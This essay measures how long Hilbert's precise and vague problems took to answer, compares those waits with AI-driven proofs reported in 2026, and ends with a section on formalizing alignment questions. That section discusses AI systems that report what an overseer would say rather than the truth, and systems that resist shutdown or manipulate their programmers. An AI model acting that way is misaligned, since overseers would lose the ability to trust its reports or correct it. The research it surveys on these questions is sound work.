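In the nineteenth problem, Hilbert asked whether the solutions of regular minimization problems are always analytic. Sergei Bernstein proved in 1904 that they are if they depend on two variables and have three continuous derivatives. De Giorgi and Nash removed both restrictions in 1957–58. Hilbert had written the problem for two variables, so one could argue that Bernstein answered it after four years. Most mathematicians date the answer to 1957, because the usual methods for proving that a solution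 exists do not guarantee three derivatives.

### The partly precise problems 5, 9 and 22

In his theory of continuous groups, Sophus Lie assumed that the functions defining them can be differentiated. In the fifth problem, Hilbert asked whether a suitable choice of variables always makes this true. For example, the rule x∗y = ∛(x³ + y³) for combining two real numbers has no derivative at (0, 0), but in terms of the new variable u = x³ it is ordinary addition. In 1952 Andrew Gleason, Deane Montgomery and Leo Zippin proved that such a choice exists for every continuous group that looks like ordinary space near each of its points. They needed definitions of a continuous group and of such a space that topologists had settled only around 1930. Hilbert, however, had described groups that move the points of another space, and a more general reading of the problem is still open, so the Simons Foundation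 lists it as resolved only for some cases.

The ninth problem grew out of a law that Gauss first proved in 1796. For two odd primes p and q, p leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by q exactly when q leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In that case, exactly one of the two statements is true. For example, 17 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 13, and 4 is a square, so some square must leave remainder 13 when divided by 17. One such square is 8² = 64 = 3·17 + 13. Hilbert wanted such laws for higher powers in every number field. Artin stated a general law in 1923 and proved it in 1927. Most number theorists now consider the ninth problem unfinished, because they interpret it by its broader title and want a law that also covers equations that Artin's does not.

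Uniformization, the subject of the twenty-second problem, means describing a curve by functions that have a single value at each point. The equation x² + y² = 1 gives two values of y for most values of x, but x = cos t and y = sin t each have one value for every t. In 1907 Henri Poincaré and Paul Koebe independently proved that every analytic relation between two complex variables can be described this way. Hilbert also mentioned relations between three or more variables, and work on those continues.

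### The vague problems 11 and 12

In the eleventh problem, Hilbert asked for a theory of quadratic equations whose coefficients and solutions belong to a number field. In 1924 Helmut Hasse gave a test for solutions in fractions (and their counterparts in other number fields). An equation such as x² + y² = 3z² has a non-zero solution exactly if it has one in real numbers and remainders on division by powers of primes don't rule one out. This equation fails the test at the prime 3. The sum of two squares is divisible by 3 only if both squares are, so x and y must be divisible by 3. Then x² + y² is divisible by 9, so z is divisible by 3 too. Any whole-number solution could therefore be divided by 3 again and again, which is impossible unless x, y and z are all zero.

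Hasse's test does not work for whole numbers. The equation x² + 11y² = 3 has the solution x = y = 1/2 but no whole-number solution, and checking remainders never rules one out. The theory of whole-number solutions has grown a great deal since Hasse, but there is no agreed point at which it would be complete.

The twelfth problem extends a theorem of Leopold Kronecker about equations with rational coefficients. If the symmetries of such an equation give the same result in any order, its roots are combinations of values of e^(iπz) at fractions z. For example, if ζ = e^(2πi/5), then √5 = 1 + 2(ζ + 1/ζ). Hilbert wanted functions that play the same part for any number field. Teiji Takagi completed the case of fields built from the square root of a negative number in 1920. Mathematicians have found suitable functions for other fields only in some cases, and Hilbert did not specify which functions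 would count. The Simons Foundation says mistakes in his statement of the problem probably delayed progress.

### A survival curve for the precise parts

The median wait for the precise parts with answers is 34 years, leaving out problem 19, whose date is debatable. The waits are 0 years for part 3, 10 for 18a, 27 for 17, 28 for 18b, 34 for 7, 58 for 14, 63 for 1a, 98 for 18c and 126 for 8a. The median is too low as a typical wait for all the precise parts because it excludes the open ones, which have waited longest.

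Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each such patient is a censored observation, because the researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. In 1958 the American statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to use such observations. At each time when something happens, one counts how many cases were still under observation just before (n) and how many ended then (d). The estimated share of cases that last longer than t is the product of the factors for all the times up to t:

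S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)(1 − d₃/n₃)…

A censored case counts in n until its observation ends and never counts in d. The median is the time at which S(t) falls to one half.

Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture are censored observations of 126 years. With these two and problem 19, there are twelve parts.

| Years since 1900 | Part answered | Open just before | Share still open after |
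|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 92% |
| 10 | 18a | 11 | 83% |
| 27 | 17 | 10 | 75% |
| 28 | 18b | 9 | 67% |
| 34 | 7 | 8 | 58% |
| 57 | 19 | 7 | 50% |
| 58 | 14 | 6 | 42% |
| 63 | 1a | 5 | 33% |
| 98 | 18c | 4 | 25% |
| 126 | 8a | 3 | 17% |

For example, the share still unanswered after 10 years is (1 − 1/12)(1 − 1/11) = 10/12. The curve reaches one half at 57 years and drops below it at 58, so the median is about 58 years. Because all twelve problems were posed in 1900, none drops out of the data before the last answer, and simple counting gives the same result. The formula matters more when questions date from different years.

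The table of all 23 problems also includes three precise parts that Hilbert mentioned only in passing: the well-ordering of the real numbers (4 years), the sheets of a fourth-degree surface (72 years) and the packing of tetrahedra (open). Adding them leaves the median at 58 years.

### Why there is no such curve for the vague problems

A survival curve requires an event to time, such as a patient's death or, for a precise question, an answer that experts accept. A vague problem has no such event. One could count the fifteenth problem as solved after 30 years, when van der Waerden gave Schubert's method a foundation, or after 120 years, when Duan and Zhao published their formula. One could also count it as still open, because specialists do not agree that the work is complete. Each choice is defensible, and there is no statistical way to choose between them. The twenty-third problem has no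 candidate event.

What one can date is the first exact question within each vague entry that somebody answered.

| Vague entry | First exact part with an answer | Years since 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hamel's smooth geometries, 1903 | 3 |
| 12 | Imaginary quadratic fields, 1920 | 20 |
| 11 | Quadratic equations in fractions, 1924 | 24 |
| 15 | Van der Waerden's foundation, 1930 | 30 |
| 6 | Axioms of probability, 1933 | 33 |
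| 16 | Ovals of degree 6, 1969 | 69 |
| 23 | None | – |

The median of 30 years for vague requests is not directly comparable with the 58 for precise parts, because a vague request can give rise to many exact questions and the table records only the earliest success. Ten of the twelve precise parts were still open after ten years. If a request led at once to five unrelated exact questions with the same chances, there would be a (10/12)⁵, or about 40%, chance that all five were still open after ten years. About 60% of such requests would therefore have a first answer within ten years, although the median for each question on its own would be 58. A first answer may also cover only a small part of the request. In the sixth problem, Kolmogorov's axioms came after 33 years, while the derivation of fluid equations took until 2025 and covers only thin gases.

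The waiting times for the eight partly precise problems depend on how one reads them. On the most generous readings, the waits are 7 years for problem 22, 8 for problem 21, 27 for problem 9, 31 for problem 2, 52 for problem 5, 57 for problems 13 and 20, and 70 for problem 10, so the median lies between 31 and 52 years. But the Simons Foundation lists only problems 10 and 21 of these eight as resolved without qualification. By that count, the other six are still open after 126 years, and the median wait cannot yet be calculated. The data therefore cannot show whether loosely worded questions take longer to answer than exact ones.

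### Formalization time and answer time

In seven cases, one can date both the exact statement and either the answer or the time the question has stayed open.

| Question | Formalization time | Answer time |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Continuum hypothesis, counted from the axioms | 22 | 41 |
| 9. Reciprocity laws | 23 | 4 |
| 5a. Continuous groups | about 30 | about 22 |
| 2. Consistency, in Gödel's form | 31 | 0 |
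| 10. Diophantine equations | 36 | 34 |
| 6b. Thin gases | 49 or 58 | 75 or 66 |
| 13b. Seventh degree, algebraic functions | 75 | at least 51 |

The median formalization time is 31 years and the median answer time is 34, so formalizing these questions took about as long as answering them. Formalizing took longer in four of the seven cases.

Both medians need care. In the tenth problem, most of the formalization time passed before anyone had a strong reason to define the missing word, and the same may be true of other problems. The exact statement and the answer can also come from the same work, as they did for Gödel, and then the division between them means little. The formalization median is also too low, because the list includes only questions that somebody made exact. If the list left out the thin gases, which are one part of the sixth problem, and counted each of the seven vague entries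 as a whole, it would have exact statements for only six of thirteen entries after 126 years, too few to give a median formalization time.

The algebraic version of the thirteenth problem shows how the Kaplan–Meier estimate behaves when clocks start at different times. After 41 years, two of the seven questions remain under observation, so S is 2/7. The algebraic question drops out at 51 years, the time elapsed since 1975. At 66 years (or 75), only the question about gases is left, and its answer makes the last factor 1 − 1/1 = 0. Taken literally, the curve implies that every question gets an answer within 75 years, but its right-hand end is very weak evidence because it depends on only one or two cases.

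### How far the figures depend on judgement

Twelve cases are too few for a reliable median. If they were independent draws from a large population of similar questions, each would have an even chance of falling below the population's true median. The chance that at most two of the twelve fall below it is 79/4096, or about 2%, and the chance that at most two fall above it is the same. With about 96% confidence, the true median therefore lies between the third-shortest wait and the third-longest, or 27 and 126 years. That range is too wide to be much use for planning. In 1950, seven of the twelve were still open, so the median could not yet be calculated.

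Hindsight may also have influenced the grades, and the two doubtful ones among the twelve are a way to test this. Dropping the continuum hypothesis changes the median from 58 years to 57. Problem 19 matters more. If Bernstein answered it in 1904, which is as reasonable a reading as the one used here, the curve reaches one half at 34 years and stays there until 58, so the median could be any figure in that range.

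Hilbert's fame probably shortened some of the waits. The two earliest answers among the twelve came from people close to him. Dehn was his student, and Bieberbach took his doctorate in Göttingen in 1910. If nobody had ever taken up those two questions, the median would lie between 63 and 98 years. That assumption is extreme, but a less famous author's list would have drawn less effort to every question. Fame cannot explain the long waits, because the Riemann hypothesis attracted more effort than almost any other problem in mathematics and took the longest of those with an answer.

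Precision is also hard to separate from difficulty and from the state of each subject. Waits for the twelve precise parts ranged from a few months to more than 126 years, so exact wording alone is a poor guide to how hard a question is. Most of these parts come from number theory, algebra and the geometry of solids, whose basic terms were settled by 1900. Many of the vague entries concern subjects whose terms were still changing, such as physics and topology. If the vague problems did take longer, the immaturity of those subjects could have caused both the vagueness and the delay.

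Later mathematicians have also reversed some verdicts. A table like this one made in 1980 would have listed the twenty-first problem as proved after eight years. Experts also accepted Maurer's and Dulac's mistaken theorems for a time. The precise parts seem safer, partly because computers have checked sphere packing, the Riemann hypothesis and the independence of the continuum hypothesis. Even if one of the six earliest answers were wrong and its question still open, the median would rise only to between 58 and 63 years.

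A problem's grade can change without any new mathematics. In 2020 the Simons Foundation marked ten of the 23 problems as unresolved and left the other 13 unmarked. Its June 2026 list describes only seven as simply resolved. Nobody had overturned a proof of the other six (problems 1, 4, 5, 13, 19 and 20). The Foundation had replaced its single mark with labels such as "It's complicated" and "Resolved for some cases". The June list also has the eighth problem as unresolved, whereas on 4 December Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* described the hypothesis as solved. That change reflects a new proof, but a reader who compared only the labels could not tell it from a change in grading.

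## How fast other open problems were answered, before and after the AI proofs of 2026

Twelve precise parts of Hilbert's list are too few to show how long precise questions usually stay open. Two larger collections of conjectures suggest that, until recently, mathematicians settled about 1% of well-known conjectures each year, or somewhat fewer. In 2026 people using AI systems raised that rate about fiftyfold.

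### Two collections of conjectures

In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They based their estimate on 18 solved problems, and a reader objected that a sample without open problems leaves out the longest waits.

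Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a larger sample that included open problems. They took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and dropped 16 they could not date. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

The number of new conjectures in this sample grew by about 2% a year, so most of them are young, and long waits look rarer than they are. To correct for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated collections that grew at the same rate, drew a waiting time for each conjecture from an assumed distribution, and adjusted the distribution until the results resembled the real data. They left out waits of less than 20 years, because Wikipedia probably omits many conjectures that somebody settled quickly. The simplest distribution that fitted was the exponential one, in which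 the share still open after t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt), with λ = 0.01 per year.

Under this formula, an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled in any given year, however old it is. The average wait is 1/λ = 100 years. The half-life is only ln 2/0.01 = 69 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected its own set of Wikipedia conjectures in 2014 and updated it in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a Kaplan–Meier curve, which takes the open conjectures into account, and an exponential fit with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to "about 100 years". This is further from Hisano and Sornette's 100 years than it seems, because theirs is an average wait, and a half-life of 117 years means an average wait of 169 years and a yearly rate of 0.6%. For comparison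 with the half-life, the median wait for the precise parts of Hilbert's list is about 58 years.

A constant yearly rate is a little surprising. If some questions are easier than others, people should answer the easy ones first, and the rate for the rest should fall. Growth in the number of mathematicians pushes the rate up. The two trends may roughly cancel, but they may not keep doing so. Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions fitted about as well, and they doubt that such data allow a meaningful conclusion. Bergal's fit leaves out the last point, at 750 years, because the share still open there is zero and the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

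Both samples depend on which conjectures became famous. Conjectures settled within a few years seldom become famous, which makes waits look too long. But people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make waits look too short. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Hisano and Sornette put the chance of an answer to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. They say this figure allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant rate of 1% a year over the 53 years since the question was posed in 1971 gives the same result, since 1 − e^(−0.53) = 0.41. The question was still open in 2012, so at that constant rate the chance of an answer in the remaining 12 years was only 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. The question is still open.

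A conjecture is a definite statement that somebody expects to be true, so both collections contain only precise problems. Neither provides evidence about vague requests, such as Hilbert's call for axioms of physics.

### The Clay problems and the DARPA challenges

Six of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems of 2000 are precisely worded. The seventh, on Yang–Mills theory, leaves more room for argument about whether a construction is the intended one. The Taiwanese news report *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reviews all seven.

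| Clay problem | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Grigori Perelman's proof, 2002–03 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI's proof that a flow can break down, September 2026 |
| Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI's proof of existence, October 2026; mass gap open |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude's proof, November 2026 |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Open, with partial results |
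| Hodge conjecture | Open, with partial results |
| P versus NP | Open |

Only one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, had an answer before September 2026. At a rate of 1% a year, the expected number answered after 26 years is 7 × (1 − e^(−0.26)), or 1.6. At AI Impacts' rate, it is 1.0. The Clay problems were therefore being answered at about the usual rate until the AI results.

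The second list comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Benjamin Mann presented its 23 mathematical challenges in August 2007 (Modha, 2007, *Dr. Benjamin Mann's 23 Mathematical Challenges*), and the agency invited research proposals on them that September. Most of the challenges are loosely worded, as the full text in *Move over Hilbert, here comes DARPA* (2011) shows. The first is to develop a mathematical theory of the brain that is "predictive rather than merely biologically inspired". The last is "What are the Fundamental Laws of Biology?"

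Only three of DARPA's 23 questions are precise: the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the smooth Poincaré conjecture in dimension 4. The last is the claim that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in papers dated 4 December 2026, with the main result checked in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Two of the three precise questions now have answers, after 19 years.

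Nobody can give a similar count for the other twenty, because one could claim progress on most of them and also argue that none is finished. The tenth, for instance, is to build a stronger theory of how shapes fold and fit into space that "can give insight into protein folding". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020, but it uses a neural network, not the geometric theory DARPA described. The seventeenth is to explain how the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics, accounts for the symmetries of physics. In 2024 a group of mathematicians proved the main conjecture in the geometric part of that program, but their proof does not answer DARPA's question.

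Some mathematicians disliked the list from the start. A commenter in *Challenges for the Future* (2007), an online discussion, called it "abysmal" and thought it silly to request proposals for breakthroughs on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the list's precise entries. Even a precise question can be a poor basis for a grant if nobody has a plausible approach to it.

### The Navier–Stokes result

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

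The Clay Institute's official text for the Navier–Stokes problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution. Statements A and B say that a flow that starts smooth and has no outside force stays smooth forever, either in all of space (A) or in a box whose opposite sides are joined (B). Statements C and D say that, in each of these settings, some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth outside force. A and C could both be true, because a fluid might always stay smooth without an outside force and still break down under a specially designed one.

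OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on 8 September 2026. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company assigned A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. Meanwhile, a separate set of about 100 agents had shown in 50 hours that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force, and OpenAI gave this result to the groups working on Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

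The fluid starts at rest, and the force creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long thin thread. The central region shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite even though its speed grows without limit. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth, because the acceleration, pressure, momentum transport and viscosity terms in the equations all become enormous and have to cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

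The official text of the problem allows the designed force, so the proof settles the problem as written. 陳 reports that critics think the force exploits a loophole. They have a point about the physics, since most people who care about the question want to know what a fluid does by itself. On 20 November Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof of breakdown without any force, which would meet this objection. They had not released the key computer calculation by 29 November. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the Clay Institute's rules would in any case require publication and a wait of at least two years.

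### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The Navier–Stokes result needed a large dedicated effort, but the results OpenAI released a month later did not. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

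OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. The number of problems attempted is useful because AI companies seldom publish it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics comes from announced successes.

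Complete Lean proofs existed for 42% of the problems, and readers had to find any mistakes in the rest themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated one argument and the other two papers relied on that argument, according to Retraction Watch. Lean reliably catches errors of this sort. At least one of the three manuscripts concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

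On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released them in a different way. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups that would try to understand them. One result was the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Computer scientists had used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. The refutation does not settle P versus NP, because the new method is faster than exponential but still too slow to meet that question's definition of quick.

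### The change in the rate

Measuring the change requires a set of problems chosen without regard to how they turned out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many in each band of the ranking had been solved by people or machines.

| Rank | Solved per year, 1975–2025 | Solved per year, since May 2026 |
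|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 62% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 60% |

The older rate agrees with Hisano and Sornette's 1%, although Binder used different data. In about six months, 95 of the top 300 problems were answered, including 32 of the top 100. That is more of the top 100 than were answered from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, no more than four of them were answered in any one year.

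At 60% a year, the half-life falls from 69 years to about 14 months. Even if half of the 95 answers turned out to be wrong, the rate would still be about 25 times the old one.

Extending the new rate into the future is riskier, because AI may have solved the problems that suit current systems first, and the rest may take longer. But the systems are still improving, and Binder found little sign that the problems AI had solved were of an unusual type. About a third of the AI results were disproofs, the same share as among human results of the last decade. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones.

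Binder estimates that solving one of these problems cost an average of about $110 in computing, based on nine cases, and that writing a proof in Lean cost about $940. Both figures are rough because the companies publish little data. Navier–Stokes cost far more, about $2.7 million. If the averages are anywhere near right, computing costs are no longer a serious obstacle to answering most precisely stated questions.

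Binder's ranking also favours precise questions, because a problem needs a recognizable name before anyone can count mentions of it. The increase is therefore evidence only about precise problems.

### The statement is what the checker tests

An exact statement used to matter mainly because it let experts agree on whether an answer was right. It matters more when machines do the searching and checking. A human referee can reject an answer that fits the wording of a problem but misses its point, while a program that checks proofs accepts it. A search that tries thousands of approaches is also likely to find such an answer if it is easier than the intended one.

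Hilbert's own list contains an example, since its English wording of Goldbach's conjecture mistakenly says "every integer". If someone put that wording into Lean, the program would accept 11 as a disproof, as 11 is not the sum of two primes. The Navier–Stokes result is a milder case, because the agents succeeded with the version that allowed a force. So is OpenAI's first Yang–Mills theorem, which was slightly too weak.

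Checking a formal statement is often much easier than checking the proof. OpenAI's quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function already in Mathlib. On 10 October, however, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) describes HumanLean, a tool that flags mismatches between AI-written papers and their Lean statements. A test on nine papers found no errors, but those papers are a tiny part of the release.

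A vague problem has no short, precise statement to read, and this affects which problems people give to AI systems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, favours concrete questions with checkable answers and leaves out looser work such as building theories.

### Explanation as the scarce work

Fields medalist Terence Tao argues that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance of them. He divides work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to understand and accept it, and making it part of the subject's standard theory. AI has sped up the first two far more than the rest, so unread proofs will pile up. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain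 as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

Tao reasons that solving problems used to be a fair measure of overall progress, because someone who solved a hard problem usually also found a new technique, trained students in it and explained it to colleagues. When machines pursue only solutions, these benefits no longer come automatically. He links this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

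The main objection is that explanations may be scarce only for a short time. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems but stay unable to explain them. According to the essay, its argument doesn't assume this, and requires only that a proof not be accepted until it has been explained. Tao also expects AI to write better explanations, but he warns that a text can be too smooth, since signs of struggle in a human proof show readers where the difficulty lies.

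Specialists quickly explained the quasi-Riemann proof but have not yet explained the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Explaining proofs is clearly slower than finding them at present, but a few months of experience cannot show whether it will remain so.

Tao's five stages begin with a problem that somebody has already stated, as *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out. The paper argues that the scarcity is in judging whose intuition to trust and what is worth formalizing. For Hilbert's vague problems, the work that comes before the first stage took decades, and a faster search for proofs does not directly shorten it.

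AI does not seem to have settled any vague problem in 2026. The closest case is Yang–Mills theory, where people had to decide what the proof should establish, and half of the problem is still open. AI has also helped with the search for a complete mathematical definition of the Standard Model, which describes all the known particles and forces except gravity. One approach replaces continuous space with a grid of points. But the weak nuclear force acts only on left-handed particles, and the usual grids produce unwanted right-handed partners. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes how he and the model GPT-6 Astra worked out a candidate definition that is meant to avoid this. Astra helped turn the idea into a detailed proof, but physicists still have to decide whether the candidate defines the theory they wanted.

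## What the record can say about alignment questions that are not yet stated exactly

Many questions about AI alignment are not yet stated exactly enough for anyone to look for a proof. Two examples are what it means for an AI system to report what it knows and what it means for one to accept correction. Neither is precise under the rule used for Hilbert's problems.

### Reporting what a system knows

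An AI system may know things that its developers cannot check, such as whether a piece of code contains a subtle flaw. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a system to report what it knows, however it stores that knowledge. The question is only partly precise. Most people understand it, but experts have not agreed on what it means for a neural network to know something, and "honest reporting" can mean more than one thing.

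*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the question exactly. It describes the world as a set of variables that influence one another, and the system's beliefs as a second description of the same variables. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. In the paper's example, a system reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and has to say whether the sun shone. If it considers sunshine 70% likely, "yes" is the honest answer even if the day was cloudy.

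They then proved that a training method is not sure to produce an honest system if it depends only on behaviour and does not favour one equally capable system over another. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge code and labels every training example correctly. The system can score perfectly either by reporting whether the code works or by reporting what the engineer would say, because the two differ only on code that would fool the engineer, and the training examples include none. A method of this kind may produce either kind of system. If the engineer instead mislabels some examples in a learnable pattern, every fully capable system imitates the engineer.

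The question therefore took five years to formalize, and the answer came in the same paper, as it did with Gödel's second theorem. But the exact version leaves out a hard part of the original, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables. A very capable system might not, and they ask what an honest answer would mean if nothing in its picture of the world matches the question. Their theorem also doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that choose between equally capable systems by inspecting their internals.

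*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instead calls a system honest if it claims things only as strongly as its evidence justifies and admits what it doesn't know. This can be measured from behaviour alone. Suppose a system gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Stating the first one flatly is honest according to Friedl and colleagues, but dishonest under this definition, because the system thinks that answer is probably wrong. The 2025 alignment agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute calls honesty "relatively easy to be precise about", but also lists finding a formal definition of it among its open problems.

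### Accepting correction

Nate Soares and colleagues raised the second question in 2015, under the name corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists their four conditions: the system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair safety measures that break, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi 2025) takes five conditions from the 2015 paper, which are mostly about a shutdown button and do not include altering the system. The request as a whole is vague, because nobody has a test for when a system accepts correction in general, but the part about shutdown is partly precise.

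Even that part has several versions. Elliott Thornley's requires a system to shut down when somebody presses the button, not to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe should be free to encourage its own shutdown. He also limits the requirement to specified circumstances. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes another version, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in which the system must keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown.

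Nayebi proved that no choice of rewards satisfies all five conditions if a system maximizes a single stream of rewards and can rewire them, and if some catastrophes look rewarding to it. Nayebi also proved a positive result, which replaces the single stream with five separate rewards. In the simplest case, the system can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person's approval. One of the rewards gives a point for waiting and takes one away for either alternative. Its weight makes this difference larger than anything the system could gain from the other four, so the best policy is always to wait. The theorem shows that the conditions for a single step are compatible, but it assumes the rewards are in place. Nayebi leaves teaching them accurately to ordinary machine learning.

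He also proved that no method can decide, for every system an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the conditions. The proof uses the halting problem, as the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem did. As with Diophantine equations, there are methods for restricted cases. Here, they can decide whether a system will violate the conditions within a fixed number of steps.

The first exact versions of the two alignment questions took two and five years, compared with a median of 30 years for the first answered part of Hilbert's vague entries. Corrigibility's came in 2017, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which an AI system accepts shutdown because its goal is to do what a person wants and it is uncertain what that is. But specialists have not accepted any of these versions as the question they care about. The 2017 game, for example, assumes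 a system that is already trying to do what the person wants, and building such a system is most of the problem.

### Whether exact statement has to come first

The argument that stating a question exactly can be the hard part goes back at least to *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. His example was the study of causes. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers turned this into software that works in seconds. Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at getting from mathematics to engineering, but much worse at getting from philosophy to mathematics "without leaving anything out". For instance, some able thinkers wrongly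 believed, for subtle reasons, that the problem of learning from experience had been solved by Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that favours the shortest programs that reproduce the data. He feared that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first AI that improves itself.

Soares and Benja Fallenstein made a related case in MIRI's 2014 research agenda. They argued that if people have to judge practical systems before anyone has formalized the problems those systems are meant to solve, they can rely only on intuition. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for less, treating exact statement as one of two ways to make progress. He wrote in *Reform AI Alignment* (2023) that a science needs either data or "a clear mathematical theory", so that something outside the researcher can show when the researcher is wrong. Alignment had neither until very recently.

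UK AISI's alignment team organizes its work around this argument. It takes a proposed method, writes out the case that it would be safe, and looks for gaps that specialists in existing fields could fill. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge under rules meant to make honest answers win. The team thinks there are enough well-defined problems for ten times as many theorists. For some problems, though, the task is still to find the definition. The problem list for UK AISI's Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers, includes formalizing the intuition that avoiding deliberate mistakes is easier than avoiding all mistakes. The project's two main challenges, set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, are both vague by Hilbert's standards. They are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not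 attempt them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic by analysing its computations, and then to train the network to lower that estimate. Its central conjecture is that such an analysis can always do at least as well as running the network on random inputs. In ARC's illustration, a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average score up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. If someone tests 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd, sampling suggests an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC instead starts from a general argument that both scores are equally common, without assuming that untested numbers resemble tested ones. It therefore counts only the surplus of 40 and divides by 2³⁰, which gives an average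 of almost zero, far closer to the truth.

Other parts of ARC's plan are less exact. ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" analysis it wants. It would also like to detect when a network does well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has managed to turn that goal into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture". In the same account, the most neglected part is the question of what the system should be aligned to. These gaps may be closing. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that most of the questions raised there had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025.

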